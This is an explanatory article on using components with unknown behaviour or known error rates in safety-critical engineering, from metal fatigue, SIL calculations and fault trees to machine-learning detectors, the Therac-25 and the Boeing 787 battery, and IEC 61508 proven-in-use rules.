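# Using components with unknown behaviour or known error rates in safety-relevant engineering

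## Known error rates, unknown behaviour and the terms engineers use

Safety-relevant engineering is the design of systems that can injure people when they go wrong, such as aircraft, chemical plants, railways and medical devices. Engineers have to build these systems from imperfect parts. Valves stick, axles crack, programs contain mistakes, and some parts were in general use for decades before anyone could say what made them fail. These imperfect parts now include trained models, such as neural networks that find objects in camera images.

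Engineers have never required a full explanation of a part before using it. If they had, the railways would have had to stop running in the 1840s. In practice, whether an engineer may use a part that nobody can fully explain depends on what the engineer does know about it. An engineer can know how often a part fails without knowing why, or the reverse.

### Knowing how often, and knowing why

Metal fatigue is the classic case of a failure whose rate engineers measured without knowing its mechanism. A metal part breaks after many repetitions of a load that it would easily survive once. In 1842 a locomotive axle broke this way at Versailles, and 60 people died (Schütz, 1996, *A History of Fatigue*). From 1858 August Wöhler, an engineer on a Prussian railway, fitted axles with a scriber that scratched the largest bend of each trip onto a zinc plate. After 22,000 km of running, he put the peak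 force at 1.33 times the force from the standing load. He reckoned that an axle met fewer than one such peak per mile, so an axle with a working life of 200,000 miles would be safe if it could survive 200,000 bends of the largest size.

He then built machines that repeatedly loaded axles and test pieces until they broke, and by 1870 he had tables relating the size of the load swing to the number of cycles a part would last. His successors turned the tables into curves. In 1910 the American engineer Basquin fitted the curves with a formula that is still in use and has no term for what happens inside the metal. The formula is σ = C·Nⁿ, where σ is the size of the stress swing, N is the number of cycles to failure, and C and n are constants that come from tests.

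The explanations offered at the time were wrong. Wöhler listed crystallisation from vibration and the earth's magnetism among the "dark notions" people had tried before they accepted that the axles were too weak. The first metallurgical description came in 1903, when Ewing and Humfrey saw under the microscope that cracks begin in slip bands, narrow zones where layers of a crystal slide over one another. By then engineers had had usable design data for roughly forty years. Only around 1960 did electron microscopes reveal marks on the broken surface that matched individual load cycles, according to Schijve (2003), in *Fatigue of structures and materials in the 20th century*. Accidents continued despite the design data, and English newspapers were still reporting a "most serious railway accident of the week" in 1887. Wöhler would not extend his figures from plain sections to riveted or keyed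 joints, and asked for special tests of those. An engineer who knows the failure rate but not the mechanism has little basis for guessing what happens outside the tested conditions.

A newly written program is the opposite case. Its developers can read every line, and once they find a mistake they can usually say exactly how it produces the wrong output, but they cannot say beforehand how many mistakes remain or how often they will be triggered in service. This worried safety engineers when programmable controllers reached industrial plants in the 1980s. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes how they preferred the older hardwired relays, whose behaviour they found easier to follow and verify. A software fault could stay hidden for a long time until a particular operating condition triggered it.

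Sometimes engineers know neither how often a component will fail nor why. The developers of a newly trained neural network can inspect every parameter without being able to explain why it mistakes a shadow for a road sign, and before testing they don't know how often it will do so. The same is true of a new alloy made by a new process. Testing may then establish the rate but leave the mechanism unexplained, in which case engineers understand the network about as well as they understood railway axles in 1870. Wöhler's caution about joints also applies to the network.

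### Error, failure, hazard and accident

People often confuse these terms in everyday speech, and safety arguments go wrong when they do the same. A relay, which is an electrically operated switch, illustrates the differences. Current in a coil holds its contacts closed, and a spring opens them when the current stops. Suppose a relay in a washing machine cuts the power to the motor when someone opens the door, and the designer requires the contacts to open within 20 milliseconds.

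A relay that should ideally take 10 milliseconds to operate but takes 14 has an *error*, a gap between the actual value and the correct one, though it still meets the requirement. A *failure* is the event of the relay losing its ability to do its job, for example when its contacts weld together. The welded state is a *fault*, which lasts until somebody replaces the relay. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* draws these distinctions for a shutdown valve with a closing time of 15 seconds, and they apply equally to the relay.

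The remaining terms concern the machine and the people near it. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) is the vocabulary of IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm. Here the hazard is the spinning drum, which is present even when the relay works. The *hazardous event* is the door opening while the drum is still turning. The *accident* (a "harmful event" in IEC's vocabulary) is a hand getting caught in the drum. The relay may have failed months earlier, and if nobody opens the door mid-cycle, there will be no accident.

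A relay can also fail without endangering anyone. If the coil burns out, the spring opens the contacts and the machine stops. Engineers call this a safe failure, and they call a welded contact a dangerous failure. A welded contact also goes unnoticed until someone tests the relay or needs it to open.

### Random and systematic failure

Relay contacts wear a little each time they switch. One relay may weld after two years and another after fifteen, and no factory inspection would have told them apart. This is a *random failure*, which has a physical cause such as wear, but engineers can describe its timing only with a probability. According to *Random Failure*, an entry in IADC's drilling industry glossary, nobody can predict a single event with certainty, but the rate may well be predictable.

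Now suppose the designer chose a relay too small for the current the motor draws on starting. Every machine in the production run has the same flaw, and in any of them the relay's contacts will weld together when the motor starts under a heavy enough load. A new relay of the same type will have the same problem. This kind of failure is a *systematic failure*, which results from a flaw in specification, design or manufacture and recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures removes it. Installers and operators can introduce such flaws too. Lundteigen and Rausand's examples include a valve fitted the wrong way round and a gas detector with its cover left on after commissioning.

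Random and systematic failures are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. If heavy loads arrive at random, the undersized relay will appear to fail at random, and Lundteigen and Rausand accept that there is a case for treating such failures as random. The distinction matters when reading a data sheet, because manufacturers' failure rates cover mainly random hardware failures during a part's useful life. Manufacturers argue that their procedures have dealt with the systematic ones. Users also count failures from wear and uncorrected flaws, and the rates they see are often higher.

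### Putting numbers on failure: λ, PFD, PFH and SIL

The *failure rate*, written λ (lambda), is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. Engineers usually treat it as constant between the early period, when manufacturing defects show up, and the late period, when parts wear out. If the rate is constant, the chance that a part survives t hours is e^(−λt). A relay with λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour fails on average once in a million hours, or about 114 years, so a company running a thousand of them day and night should expect about nine failures a year.

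For a safety function that sits idle until an emergency, the useful figure is the PFD, the average probability that it fails when needed. Suppose a shutdown valve can stick without anyone noticing, at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and operators test it once a year (every 8,760 hours). Just after a test, the probability that the valve is stuck is close to zero. It then rises by roughly λ per hour, reaching about 0.0088 just before the next test. The average is half the peak, λ × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044. If the plant needs the valve once a year, the valve will be stuck when needed about once in 230 years. Testing it twice as often halves the PFD.

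For a function that is called on frequently, engineers use a different measure, the PFH, which is the average frequency of its dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen puts the dividing line at one demand a year, and the washing-machine relay gets far more than that.

IEC 61508 groups both measures into four bands, the *safety integrity levels* or SILs:

| Level | PFD (less than one demand a year) | PFH (more frequent or continuous use) |
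|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The valve's 0.0044 is in the SIL 2 band, but strictly a level applies to a complete safety function, which here consists of the sensor, the controller and the valve. The sensor and controller will account for part of the failure probability that SIL 2 allows.

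The textbook chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that the lower figures in the SIL 4 band are limits on what anyone may claim. Taken literally, the table would instead require a SIL 4 function to fail at least once in 100,000 demands. IEC says it set these limits because they represent what relatively complex systems can achieve at present. A frequency of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one dangerous failure in about 114,000 years of operation.

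A SIL is also more than a number. It determines how much redundancy the hardware needs, which software methods the developers should use, and how strict the procedures and checks have to be. Lundteigen gives two reasons for having it alongside PFD and PFH: the probabilities leave out some kinds of failure, and they give an engineer little guidance on how to build anything. The arrangement rests on a concession in the standard's introduction, that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". IEC nevertheless lets a developer who has met all the requirements treat the target figure as achieved. For software, whose failures all count as systematic under the standard, "SIL 3" is therefore mostly a statement about how people wrote and checked the program. The figure in the table comes along by convention. (Some statisticians would give software a measured failure rate,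 and others dispute that the evidence can support one.)

### Why aviation gives software a level of rigour

Civil aviation makes the same distinction more explicitly. A safety assessment begins with what would happen if a function failed, and the severity of that outcome sets an upper limit on the failure's average probability. A minor failure condition, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, may have a probability of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour, and more severe ones must be rarer. Analysts then divide the limit among the hardware components. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that software receives no share because the aviation guidelines intentionally avoid giving it a failure probability. Instead, software receives a *development assurance level* (DAL), from A to E, based on how severe its failure would be.

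An analyst can estimate a failure rate (λ) for a pump from the wear seen in a few thousand pumps in service, and use it in calculations. Software does not wear out, and every copy of a program has the same design errors. There is "no agreed way of calculating the failure rate" for such errors, according to Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*, a guide to the main guideline for airborne software. Developers therefore try to find and remove the errors by reviewing plans and designs, tracing each requirement through to the code and testing against the requirements. They do more of this work when a failure would be more severe.

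No agreed formula converts a level of rigour into a frequency of failure, or a frequency into a level. The level is a judgement about how much care in development is enough, given how serious a failure would be. Airbus, commenting on a 2016 regulatory proposal, objected that assigning a level is not a safety objective at all. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, accepted the comment only in part. It replied that for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" is translated into a level of confidence in the development process.

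Hardware can also lack a known failure probability. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American regulator, the FAA, exempts emergency lighting and certain escape equipment from the probability requirement because evacuations vary so much that nobody can determine how likely each scenario is. The FAA asks for particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. Much of the difficulty with trained models likewise comes from not knowing the circumstances in which they will have to work.

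### The machine-learning component

A *machine-learning component* is one or more trained models together with the processing needed to run them, treated as a single part of a system. Pai's example is a device that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a "No Entry" sign. The component consists of software that prepares the pictures from a forward-facing camera, a neural network that marks each picture as containing a sign or not, and a final step that confirms the sign if the network has found it in enough of 12 successive pictures.

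The model at its centre is a function f that turns an input x, here a picture, into an answer. Developers obtain it by fitting it to examples. If they then freeze it, so that it no longer learns in service, it will give the same answer every time it receives exactly the same input. A picture that it gets wrong today it will get wrong next year. Each of its mistakes is therefore systematic in the full sense, and only a change to the design, such as retraining, will remove it. (Machine-learning researchers call any wrong answer an error. In the relay's terms it is closer to a failure, and Pai treats it as one.)

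The pictures arrive in no fixed order, however. Weather, light and the route across the airfield decide what the camera sees, so each possible input has some probability of turning up, and the wrong answers turn up with their inputs. This gives the model an error frequency:

P(wrong answer) = Σ P(x), summed over every input x that the model gets wrong.

For inputs that vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. The reasoning also applies to ordinary software. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* uses it to reject the view that statistics does not apply to software because all software failures are systematic.

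This example applies the definition to invented figures. At one airport, 95% of the pictures show clear daylight, 4% show rain and 1% show a low sun behind the sign. The model is always right in clear daylight, wrong in a quarter of the rainy pictures and always wrong when the sun is low behind the sign. Its error frequency is 0.25 × 4% + 1%, or 2%. At another airport, 86% of the pictures show clear daylight, 4% show rain and 10% show the low sun, so the same model has an error frequency of 0.25 × 4% + 10%, or 11%.

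An error frequency therefore depends on both the model and its surroundings, and it means little without a stated *operating domain*, the range of conditions in which the component is meant to work and for which its evidence holds. Pai considers a careful description of how likely the different inputs are a key requirement in defining that domain. Engineers have to estimate the sum from a sample, because there are far too many inputs to calculate it exactly and nobody has recorded the correct answer for most of them. The definition also counts all wrong answers equally, although a missed sign and a false alarm have quite different consequences, and it gives a frequency per input, whereas λ is a rate per hour.

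People disagree about whether such a figure can be used for a model the way the failure rate λ is used for a relay. Pai expects aviation regulators to require these components to have both a development assurance level, as software does, and a probability target, as hardware does.

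## Setting a safety target and dividing it among the parts

Engineers start from the harm they want to prevent, decide how often they can tolerate it, and divide that frequency among the parts that could cause it. Each part's share determines its probability target, such as the one Pai expects regulators to set for the sign detector. Once engineers have a design, they add up the parts' actual failure rates to check that the total stays within the tolerable frequency. Most of the difficulty comes from parts whose failure rates are unknown.

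### From hazard to target

In aviation the work begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aircraft and its systems have to do, such as slowing the aircraft after landing or showing the pilots their speed, and ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. They can do this early in the design, without knowing why a part might fail. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind that is dangerous close to the ground. The software may be very complex, but its failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and no prediction at all. An engineer can usually list the failures of a neural network in the same way, without understanding its parameters.

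The engineers then grade each failure by severity, on a scale that the FAA and EASA share:

| Severity | What the failure would do | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | 10⁻³ |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload, possibly with injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
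| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

These limits are order-of-magnitude figures. The FAA may accept a calculated figure of twice the limit for a major failure and three times the limit for the two worst grades, because component failure data are rarely precise enough to justify more exact limits.

British regulators arrived at 10⁻⁹ by a rough division when they certified Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those to the aircraft's systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Because adding up every hazard to check that total was impractical, they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA has kept these figures on the grounds that aircraft designed this way have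 been acceptably safe in service. However, an unusual design with 500 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would comply but exceed the 10⁻⁷ total fivefold.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million flight hours. A failure at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would have about a 9% chance of happening at least once in that time.

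### No single failure may be catastrophic

In addition to a numerical probability target for catastrophic failures, the FAA requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Designers have to assume that any one part can fail on any flight. They must also count several failures as one if they cannot show that the failures are independent, so two pumps that share a power supply may count as a single pump.

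The single-failure rule has a narrow exception for failures that any knowledgeable and experienced person would agree will not happen. Applicants may not use a probability calculation to argue for the exception. This makes sense because nobody can observe a rate as low as 10⁻⁹ before the aircraft enters service, so the calculation depends on assumptions about failure rates, independence and maintenance, any of which could be wrong. The single-failure rule limits the damage from a wrong assumption about one part.

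It is also the most useful rule in aviation for a designer with a part whose behaviour is unknown, because the designer knows before anyone collects data that the part cannot be the only protection against a fatal accident.

### Dividing the target with a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram with the unwanted event at the top and its possible causes branching out below. Where any one of several causes is enough, the tree has an OR gate, and the analyst adds their probabilities (a close approximation when they are small). Where all the causes must occur together, it has an AND gate, and the analyst multiplies them. Multiplying is valid only if the causes are independent, and a later section shows how much a shared cause changes the result.

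Early in the design, engineers start with the target at the top of the tree and give each branch a share, which becomes the requirement for whoever supplies that part. Once they have chosen the parts, they put in the actual failure rates and calculate upwards. They usually combine this with a failure modes and effects analysis, in which they consider in turn how each part could fail and follow the effects up to the whole aircraft. This can reveal failures that nobody thought to put in the tree.

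A worked example from the FAA shows that meeting the overall target is not always enough. On a flight of 2.5 hours, a catastrophe requires two failures. One is obvious as soon as it happens and has a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, so its probability is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight. The other stays hidden until a check every 1,000 hours and has a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, so its probability reaches 4 × 10⁻³ by the time of the check. The product is 10⁻⁹, which looks acceptable, but the FAA treats the combination as non-compliant because it separately limits the probability of the hidden failure to 1 in 1,000. Just before the check, about one aircraft in 250 would be one failure away from catastrophe. Checking every 250 hours would bring the hidden failure down to the limit.

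### A shutdown function, part by part

The process industries divide their targets in the same way, but usually start from a demand rate. Suppose the liquid in a tank rises to a dangerous level once every ten years, and the company will tolerate one overflow every 1,000 years. An automatic shutdown may then fail at most once in 100 demands, which is a PFD of 10⁻², the upper limit of SIL 2.

The shutdown function consists of a level sensor, a logic unit and a valve that stops the inflow. The function fails if any one of these parts fails, so the designer adds their PFDs. For the sensor and the valve, PFD = λT/2, where T is the time between tests and λ is the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until a test. The manufacturer gives the logic unit's PFD directly.

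| Part | λ per hour | PFD, tested yearly | PFD, tested every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00219 | 0.00110 |
| Logic unit | – | 0.00010 | 0.00010 |
| Valve | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00876 | 0.00438 |
| Whole function | | 0.01105 | 0.00558 |

With yearly tests, the function's probability of failure on demand is about 1.1 × 10⁻², slightly too high for SIL 2. Testing every six months reduces it to about 5.6 × 10⁻³, which comfortably meets the requirement.

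The designer can also use the table to decide where to spend money. The valve accounts for 79% of the yearly total, while a logic unit ten times better would reduce the total by less than 1%. A sensor that checks itself could replace the need to test twice a year. If its self-checks caught 60% of its dangerous failures and the operators dealt with each one promptly, the sensor's share would fall to 0.00088 and the total to 0.0097, just inside SIL 2.

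All of this assumes that a test finds every hidden fault and that repairs take no time. It also leaves out most systematic failures. For example, if someone has set the sensor's alarm level above the rim of the tank, the function will fail on every demand, but the table will still show 0.00558.

### Budgets for size and measurement

Mechanical engineers budget dimensional error in much the same way. Suppose five parts sit end to end on a shaft, and each may be up to 0.1 mm longer or shorter than its nominal length. In the worst case, all five are off by the full 0.1 mm in the same direction, and the stack is off by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 mm.

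That will almost never happen if the deviations are independent, since a long part will often sit next to a short one. Independent deviations combine as the root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.22 mm

If the lengths follow a normal distribution around the nominal value and ±0.1 mm covers three standard deviations for each part, then about 3 stacks in 1,000 will fall outside ±0.22 mm. To hold the whole stack to ±0.3 mm, a designer can allow each part ±0.13 mm using the root-sum-square method, compared with ±0.06 mm using the worst case.

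The method assumes that errors are independent, as does multiplying probabilities in a fault tree. If all five parts come from one machine with a worn tool, they may all be too long. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the ±0.22 mm becomes ±0.39 mm, and with perfect correlation it returns to ±0.5 mm. Similarly, averaging ten distance estimates from a trained model reduces their independent errors, but if fog makes all ten two metres too long, the average will also be two metres too long.

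Inspectors need an error budget for the measurement itself, because measuring introduces errors too. Suppose the gauge's calibration contributes an uncertainty of 0.015 mm, the workshop temperature 0.010 mm and the inspector's handling 0.008 mm. If these are independent, they combine to about 0.02 mm. A part that measures 0.09 mm too long could actually be 0.11 mm too long, which is outside the ±0.1 mm tolerance. Inspectors therefore often use a *guard band*, a margin just inside the limit where they reject parts. With a guard band of 0.02 mm, they accept only parts that measure within ±0.08 mm. This means they pass fewer bad parts but scrap some good ones.

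### When one line of the budget is blank

Now suppose the logic unit in the shutdown function is a new type of controller with an unknown PFD. The designer has three defensible choices.

One option is to use an upper bound. With six-monthly tests, the sensor and the valve use up 0.0055 of the permitted 0.01, leaving about 0.0045. The designer then needs good evidence that the controller's PFD is below 0.0045, but doesn't need to know its exact value. This limit is 45 times the 10⁻⁴ in the table, so testing may well be able to show that the controller meets it. The FAA accepts similar reasoning. Applicants who cannot validate an important assumption should either build extra caution into the analysis or the design, or show that the conclusion would hold across the range of uncertainty. They may relax some of that caution once they have service data.

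Designers can also assume that the worst happens. The FAA publishes probabilities that they may use without further argument, such as 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour for a fire in a cargo compartment, but it has no accepted figure for some conditions, including air colder than −70 °C. For those, the designer has to use a probability of 1 or justify a lower one. Modern microcircuits have too many possible faults to examine one by one, so the FAA suggests that the analyst can assume every failure of the chip causes the outcome in question. One rule for medical-device software also starts by assuming that the software will fail.

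Assuming that the controller always fails is the safest assumption, but it only helps if something else can still prevent the accident. It gives the shutdown function a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1, which means the function provides no protection.

The remaining option is to redesign the system by adding a float switch connected to a second valve, with no controller between them. With the same failure rates as before and tests every six months, this path would have a PFD of about 0.0055. It would meet the target even if the controller never worked, provided the controller could not interfere with it. The company could still use the controller for everyday operation, and the controller's failure rate would no longer affect the safety calculation.

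The FAA also does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to errors by flight crews or mechanics, but it treats these errors more leniently. If the warning is recognisable and the task does not overload the crew, the analyst may assume that the crew will do it correctly, which effectively puts zero crew failures into the calculation. Specialists have to review that judgement, and in complex situations they may need simulator or flight tests.

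A newly trained model usually begins as a blank line. An upper bound from testing may be enough for a share like 0.0045, as long as the tests match the operating domain. For a share near 10⁻⁹ per hour it is hard to see how it could be, and redesign becomes much more attractive. (A later section works through the budget for the runway-sign detector.)

Designers have also estimated unknown failure rates with little evidence. The Therac-25 and the Boeing 787 battery are two well-documented cases.

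### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, it gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

AECL had made a fault tree for the machine before the accidents. Much of the software came from two older models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, and had run for years without detectable errors. *System Safety*, an account of the case, explains that the analysts therefore assumed the software's design had no problems. They did include events such as the computer selecting the wrong mode. Leveson and Turner, who published the standard investigation of the accidents in 1993, report that AECL assigned this event a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ and the selection of a wrong energy 10⁻¹¹, without justifying either number. Probabilities that small add almost nothing to the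 total, so the analysis gave AECL no reason to look harder at the software.

AECL later did another analysis, which Leveson and Turner discuss in a sidebar, *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*. It assigned every software event a "generic failure rate" of 10⁻⁴ per hour, which the company said was based on the machine's past performance. The new figure was far more cautious, but it still had no connection to any particular fault. Leveson and Turner compare this to giving every possible failure of a car the same rate. AECL conceded in its report that a computer malfunction appeared in many of the fault trees, so the results depended on the rate chosen for software.

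The tree was still useful because its structure does not depend on the numbers. It showed which single failures could hurt a patient, and AECL hired a consultant to inspect the software behind the most dangerous ones. The consultant found no path that would go wrong in the code that scanned the beam and selected its energy, but could not be very confident in it because it was complex and used variables heavily, and time was limited. After trying twice to estimate the probability of software failure, AECL reduced its reliance on the software by fitting both functions with interlocks that worked independently of the computer.

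### The Boeing 787 battery

On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later a main battery of the same model overheated in another 787, which made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan. The American accident investigators' report on the Boston fire, NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), traces the numbers in Boeing's safety assessment and the tests behind them.

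Boeing had followed the usual procedure. Its hazard assessment classed the battery venting smoke without fire as hazardous, and venting smoke with fire as catastrophic. The limit for smoke without fire was therefore 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. To compare the design with that limit, Boeing needed a failure rate for the battery's new lithium-ion cells, which had no service history.

The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, based the rate on about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design, none of which had failed. From this, Boeing estimated that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, almost exactly the limit. By the time of the two incidents, the whole 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours, which works out to one venting in 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the estimated rate. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more ventings in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

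A third battery incident followed in January 2014. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) counts three cases of overheating cells in under 250,000 hours, a rate still about 120 times the estimate, and calls the original calculation "probably inappropriate".

The NTSB accepts that the statistical method was normal practice for parts that come from a controlled process and face similar stresses in use. But it could not find any documented comparison between the industrial cells' working conditions and those on an aircraft, where the battery has a different pattern of use and goes through repeated changes of altitude. Nobody had therefore shown that the data from the 14,000 industrial cells applied to this battery.

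I think the assessment's second weak point was more serious. Boeing assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would not spread to the other seven. The documented basis was a single test in 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a prototype. The cell released smoke, and its neighbours warmed up but did not vent. The prototype differed from the final design, its case was not electrically grounded, although it would be on the aircraft, and the test was run well below the battery's maximum operating temperature of 70 °C. Japanese investigators later ran three comparable tests. The failure spread in the two grounded batteries but not in the ungrounded one.

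This assumption also supported Boeing's claim to have met the single-failure rule. Its analysis listed no single battery failure with catastrophic effects. But a short circuit in one cell is such a failure under Boeing's own classification if it can set the whole battery on fire.

The NTSB concludes that Boeing's analysis should have considered that failure could spread from one cell to others. Reviewers would then probably have asked for better tests or for a design that could survive the failure of all eight cells. The NTSB cites an aviation guideline that recommends this kind of design when a wrong assumption could be dangerous, so that the consequences stay limited even if the assumption is wrong.

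Boeing's modifications did this by improving the insulation between cells, which made overheating less likely to spread, and by putting the battery inside a sealed steel enclosure. If the cells overheat anyway, a duct carries the heat and gases out of the aircraft. This protection does not depend on knowing exactly what caused the short circuit in the Takamatsu battery, which the Japan Transport Safety Board never established.

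## Getting a part accepted that was not designed to the standard

A designer may have good reason to think that a new controller meets its share of the error budget, but someone else still has to accept it, usually an assessor or regulator who works from a written standard. Such standards are written mostly for parts developed under them from the start. Many useful parts, such as operating systems, microchips and pressure sensors, were not developed that way, because their makers design for the majority of buyers, who do not need a safety certificate.

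Each industry has found ways to accept parts that were not designed to its standard. These ways differ a good deal, especially in how much a good service record counts and in who is responsible if that record proves misleading.

### Existing software under IEC 61508

A developer can reuse existing software under IEC 61508 if its maker followed the standard (Route 1S), if it is proven in use (Route 2S), or if a later assessment shows that it is good enough (Route 3S). The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors from a British industry group, lists the evidence for each route.

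Software that already has a certificate is easier to get accepted, but the assessor still has to check what the certificate covers. It may cover a different release or different hardware, or leave out part of the product, such as the code that handles network messages.

A part is *proven in use* if its record in earlier, comparable service shows that it is reliable enough. The supplier has to show how many copies are running, using records that an assessor can audit. Licences sold in untraceable blocks do not count, because they may never have been installed. The supplier also needs a database of reported faults, an estimate of how many faults users never reported, and evidence that the number of faults is declining. The supplier then calculates a failure rate from the operating hours and the faults, with a stated confidence, and compares it with the figure for the SIL.

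Few products run unchanged for long enough, so suppliers want to add up the operating hours of several releases. The 61508 Association allows this only if the releases form an unbroken series and the supplier gives a numerical argument for treating them as one.

The 2010 edition of the standard defined proven in use for software by pointing to a clause in the part on complete systems, which excludes software. In 2016 IEC published a specification for software alone. It requires the developer to document every combination of inputs, every sequence of execution and every timing relation that the new application will produce. All must have occurred in the earlier use with the same relative frequency, and the hardware and the pattern of demands must be identical. Software that meets these conditions can be used only up to SIL 2. IEC adds that such software may still behave unpredictably, because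 hidden internal states can change what a program does with the same inputs.

In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) explain why a large number of operating hours is not enough. They imagine a client who wants to run SIL 3 software on an operating system that has logged about 100 million hours without failing in the function concerned. That is more than the usual tables require, but the calculation behind them treats past operation as a sample of future operation. For an operating system, a single observation is the whole sequence of inputs between start-up and shut-down, which will hardly ever occur twice. Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how anyone could show that future inputs will have the same distribution as the logged ones.

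A merely similar distribution of inputs is not enough either. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. The service records usually contain no example of that combination. If the new application occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, even though every other input is the same as before. Hidden dependencies also cause unexpected failures. In one assessment, the developer was sure the software did not rely on satellite positioning, but it soon stopped working as intended when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

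Taken literally, these conditions rule out most software that accepts a wide range of inputs. They look achievable for a small routine, such as one that compares the positions of a few switches.

Assessment after the fact is for software without enough service hours. The developer writes a full specification for the new application, shows that the design meets it, and reviews and tests all parts of the code. The developer must also remove functions the application does not need, unless they can be disabled or shown to do no harm. This work requires the source code, so the route is of little use when the supplier keeps it secret.

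A supplier may also combine the routes. An old release with a long, clean record can serve as the baseline, an assessment after the fact can cover the changes since then, and the supplier can follow the standard from now on. The 61508 Association rules out using software in safety-related systems if no evidence supports its use.

The higher the SIL, the more independent the assessor should be. At SIL 1, a person who had no part in the work is enough. At SIL 2, the assessor should be an independent person or a separate department, depending on the circumstances. SIL 3 calls for a separate department or organisation, and SIL 4 for a separate organisation. These are strong recommendations, and a company that departs from them has to record its reasons.

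### Field data for hardware

Evidence that a part is proven in use addresses only the concern about design flaws. According to Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* (2025), such evidence cannot replace the rules on hardware redundancy, the calculation of dangerous random failures, or the requirements for what the system does when it detects a fault.

Designers can choose between two methods of determining how much redundancy is needed. The older method, Route 1H, uses the *safe failure fraction*, the share of a device's failures that are either safe or caught by its own diagnostics. Devices with a low fraction need more redundancy. According to *Back to the Basics 19 Route 2H*, by the certification company exida, some manufacturers improved their fraction before 2010 by adding parts whose failures had no effect. The standard's 2010 edition removed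 such failures from the formula.

It also introduced Route 2H, which drops the fraction. O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508* gives the two conditions for using it, a minimum level of redundancy and adequate failure data from users. The data must come from a similar application and environment, and the analyst must estimate their uncertainty, for example with a 90% confidence interval. exida gives the example of a subsea valve in the North Sea, for which failure rates from indoor valves handling clean fluid are of little use.

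### The third edition of IEC 61508

Voting on the third edition of the software part closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new standard. The software part absorbs the 2016 specification and extends it to systematic capability 3 and 4, the degrees of confidence in a part's design that SIL 3 and SIL 4 functions need. The 2016 text excluded these levels, so suppliers will now have requirements to work to. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists new wording and examples for the annex on proven in use, an annex that Ladkin and Littlewood had found sparse and sometimes misleading.

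This probably won't get many more parts accepted. Few developers could show identical inputs at SIL 2, and the failure-free service needed grows about tenfold with each level.

### Prior use in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries follow IEC 61511, a version of IEC 61508 for the process industries. It calls the argument from a service record *prior use*, and the plant's owner makes the final decision on acceptance. An owner may pay a supplier to do the assessment, but The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) stresses that the owner remains responsible. The owner needs at least failure records that separate safe failures from dangerous ones, the hours in use, evidence that the application is comparable, information about the manufacturer's quality system, and a record of firmware revisions.

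Many plants keep a list of approved instruments. IEC (2003), the standard's first edition, accepts such a list as support for a claim if the owner adds instruments only after enough experience and removes those that perform badly. Use outside safety functions also counts as experience, since a pressure sensor, for example, usually does the same job there.

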